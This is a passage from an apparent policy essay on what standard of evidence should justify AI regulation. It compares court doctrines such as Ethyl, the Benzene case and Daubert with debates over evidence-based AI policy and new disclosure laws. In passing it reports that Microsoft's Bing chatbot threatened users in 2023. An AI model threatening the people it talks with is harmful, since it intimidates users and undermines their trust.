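| Failing to act, by 99 to one | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The first row matches the standard of proof in most civil trials, where wrongly making a defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly denying an injured plaintiff compensation. The second row is closer to criminal law. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

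The third row could describe a safety measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion disaster. If the disaster would otherwise happen, failing to act costs $99 billion more than acting, because a government that acted would still have paid for the measure. A legislator could therefore think the disaster very unlikely and still have good reason to vote for the measure.

The threshold is higher if the measure is less effective. If it would prevent only a tenth of the damage, it would save $10 billion for its $1 billion cost, so *b* falls to 9 and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Supporters of an AI law therefore need evidence of what the law would achieve as well as of the danger from AI.

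The formula also assumes that the government must choose now. If the danger is years away and better evidence will arrive soon, waiting may be wiser than acting now or deciding never to act.

### When the stakes are enormous

If failing to act would be a billion times worse than acting wrongly, the probability needed to justify acting falls to about one in a billion. Almost any claim could then justify action, and anyone could win an argument by describing a worse disaster. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, so nobody could show that it was below that threshold.

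One answer is that acting might also do enormous harm. Restricting AI research could, with a tiny probability, prevent the discovery of a treatment that would have stopped a devastating pandemic, or leave the most powerful systems to a more reckless developer. If policymakers count the remote risks of not acting, they have to count these too, and applying the formula then means comparing two guesses.

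Another approach is to ignore a probability until some evidence supports it. This works somewhat like admissibility and has the same drawback. A real danger might go unaddressed because nobody found evidence of it in time.

The objection has less force against people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, because they don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. They still have to justify that estimate.

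### Lead in petrol

American judges faced a version of this problem in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon. Manufacturers argued that the agency first had to prove that lead from cars was harming people. A three-judge panel struck down the rule, but the full court reversed that decision by five votes to four.

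Judge J. Skelly Wright explained that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town escapes undamaged. He also explained why proof of harm was hard to get. The harm might take a lifetime to appear, but lead emissions had been at their current level for at most 20 years. Researchers could not ethically poison volunteers, and they had no unexposed group for comparison because everyone breathed the lead. People also absorbed lead from food and paint.

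Wright held that, under a precautionary law like this one, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" from an expert regulator. The EPA could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts", though it could not act on hunches. It could also regulate a less likely harm if that harm was more severe. But Wright wrote that this principle had to stay within "reasonable limits". He cited an earlier case in which judges had found the worst kind of accident at a new nuclear reactor so unlikely that regulators needed to give it only minimal consideration.

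The manufacturers wanted the EPA to rely only on scientific facts, which Wright took to mean claims that were at least 95 per cent certain. He contrasted this with the 51 per cent that civil courts require. Wright misdescribed the scientific convention, which limits how often a study will seem to find an effect when there is none, but doesn't make each finding 95 per cent likely to be true. He was right, though, that the convention need not determine when a government acts. A 95 per cent threshold would make sense only if acting on a false claim were 19 times as bad as failing to act on a true one.

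A long argument like Carlsmith's would fare much better under this standard than under the Zoloft rule, which makes an expert's testimony inadmissible if one step is unreliable. But an agency would need a similar statute to use the standard for AI. Wright also deferred to the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, whereas the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves. The EPA also started from facts that the manufacturers largely accepted, including that lead is toxic at high concentrations and that people can absorb it from the air. Nobody has comparable evidence that people will permanently lose control of AI.

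The history of petrol also shows why *a* is hard to estimate. Refiners needed a replacement for lead, and the oil industry came to favour an additive called MTBE. By the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country, according to McGarity's *MTBE*. In 1973 the EPA had considered whether a substitute for lead might be dangerous, but it examined a different group of chemicals. McGarity identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the pollution, so the pollution doesn't show that removing lead was a mistake.

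### Benzene in the workplace

Four years after *Ethyl*, the U.S. Supreme Court demanded more of an agency in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a cancer-causing chemical was known to be safe, so employers had to reduce exposure as far as feasible unless industry proved that a level was safe.

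The Court struck down the limit. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, said that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit presented a significant risk. As with Rule 702, the phrase did not apply to the risk itself, which could be far below 50 per cent. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour.

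OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty or an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. Its mistake was to skip the finding of significant risk. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at existing levels would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is about a 1 in 2,000 risk, not far below the risk that Stevens said a reasonable person might act on. OSHA might have been able to defend its limit with a figure like this, but it had refused to rely on the estimate and said that precise measurement was impossible.

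Four justices dissented, and Justice Marshall accused the plurality of ignoring the statute's plain meaning. Justice Stevens accepted that Congress could make companies prove that a substance was safe, and had done so in other laws, but he found no such requirement in this one. A legislature could put the burden of proof on AI companies, which would then lose whenever neither side could prove its case.

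Stevens also wrote that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests at exposures below its limit, to check its assumptions. In the cottonseed industry, according to a later Department of Justice brief, OSHA found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower dust limits. The medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to collect the evidence needed to measure the risk.

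### Attempts to bring Daubert into agencies

Some lawyers think *Daubert* could stop agencies from relying on poor science. In *Regulatory Daubert* (2003), Raul and Dwyer proposed that judges apply *Daubert*'s principles when they review agency rules. The Washington Legal Foundation, which often opposes regulation, argued in *Federal regulators disregard for sound science displayed in four agencies actions* (2015) that the president should impose similar standards by executive order. Courts did not take up the idea of applying *Daubert* to agencies. An article published by the Oklahoma Bar Association in 2017 noted that no court had yet used *Daubert* to make an agency exclude an expert.

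Industry had more success with Congress. The Information Quality Act, a short provision in a spending bill for 2001, lets people ask agencies to correct information they have published. Wagner compares these requests to *Daubert* motions because they often seek the complete withdrawal of a piece of research. People have used them to try to get climate models withdrawn and to challenge a brochure warning car mechanics about asbestos in brakes. She argues that many of the requests are objections to policy presented as complaints about data.

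The Information Quality Act turned out to be weaker than *Daubert*. According to the Congressional Research Service's report *The Information Quality Act*, agencies received only 85 substantive requests in two years and initially denied 45. In 2006 the Fourth Circuit held that people could not challenge such denials in court.

President Trump's May 2025 executive order on "Gold Standard Science" came closer to what the Washington Legal Foundation wanted. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) describes such science as reproducible, falsifiable, peer reviewed and clear about errors, among other things. Clarity about errors would improve almost any report on AI risk. But an agency that ignored unfalsifiable claims would have to ignore the claim that people could not regain control of a far more capable AI system.

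### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, saying that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

That year 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani published an essay calling for evidence-based AI policy. They wrote that "highly committal" policy should address only risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. This fits the formula, since a policy that would do more harm if it were mistaken needs a higher probability to justify it. Bommasani and 19 co-authors developed the argument in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They also wanted policy to produce evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before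 release and protecting outside researchers.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. AI companies control much of the information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and a record of success can mislead them. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth.

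They also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". These examples are persuasive partly because everyone now knows that tobacco kills. A fair test would also include warnings that turned out to be false, and count how often demands for evidence prevented a bad rule.

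Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. The authors later acknowledged in a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. They should have disclosed these ties to readers, but the ties don't make their argument wrong.

The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by making them document their work. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules. Process rules usually have a low *a*, so they are easier to justify. Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the cost of mistakenly making a company register its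 model practically negligible, because paperwork can be a burden for a small firm. But even a fairly large amount of paperwork would be a small burden compared with a ban on a useful product.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this problem an "evidence dilemma", because AI can advance faster than scientists can study its risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2026 report makes no policy recommendations.

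Researchers have solid data on some harms from AI, such as those from AI-generated media, but rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory for risks from future systems. A single standard of proof for "AI risk" would therefore be too strict for some subjects or too lax for others.

In 2025 several AI companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In court, an expert could not testify that a model would help a novice merely because nobody had ruled it out. But the same uncertainty can be a good reason to add a safeguard if the safeguard imposes little burden and the possible harm is very large.

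The 2025 report also described two ways to write rules under this uncertainty. Some rules take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, while others require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The first kind depends on somebody noticing the evidence in time. The second gives developers a reason to look for evidence, but could block harmless models if nobody knows how to prove a model is safe.

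### Laws that make developers produce evidence

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Since January 2026 it has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It also protects whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk is much broader than extinction and includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

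New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Laws that require AI developers to keep records can counter an incentive, created by courts, to avoid documenting risks. A company that writes down a danger may have to hand the document to someone suing it, so lawyers often advise employees to be careful about what they put in writing. Casper and colleagues cite a 1981 case in which Ford's internal communications about risk helped the other side win. If every developer must keep records, a company can't protect itself by keeping none. Casper and colleagues also suggest letting courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions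 they surveyed did this in February 2025.

These laws will produce better evidence about some questions than others. Incident reports could show how AI agents fail in ordinary use, but only if companies notice the failures and report them honestly. Audits could show whether a company follows its own framework, if the auditors are independent. Neither incident reports nor audits can show whether people would keep control of a system that nobody has built.

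### Which courtroom habits to keep

Policymakers should ask experts to disclose their methods, as courts do. A legislator who hears that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe should be able to find out how the expert reached that figure, what result would change it and who paid for the work. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence people submit to American agencies on AI policy, including their connections to the evidence they cite. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice of policies, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the choice. Advocates can still be right, but an official who hears only from them may never learn about a better option.

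Some form of cross-examination would help too. An opponent who has read the research can ask better questions than a busy politician, and a written exchange would give both sides time to check their answers. Agencies already invite public comments on proposed rules, and the EPA changed how it calculated the lead limits after refiners objected. Policymakers could also ask scientists to identify points of agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, take on that role. It has the expertise, but AI companies are among its largest contributors, so it would need to include people who don't depend on those companies.

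Experts should state the limits of their conclusions wherever they speak. The EPA's final report on lead discussed studies on both sides before concluding that the emissions were dangerous, so judges could more easily see that the agency had not ignored contrary evidence.

All-or-nothing exclusion is much less useful outside court. Suppose a legislator thinks a danger has a 1 per cent chance of being real, then reads a study whose results are twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The probability rises to about 2 per cent. That would make no difference to a jury that needed more than 50 per cent, but it could change the vote of a legislator whose threshold for acting was 1.5 per cent. If an official acting like a judge had excluded the study as too weak, the legislator would have made the wrong choice.

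The best argument for exclusion is that bad studies could mislead legislators just as they could jurors, because legislators are often no more expert and hear from far more lobbyists. But legislators can ask their own advisers to assess a study, give it little weight and come back to the question next year, none of which a jury can do.
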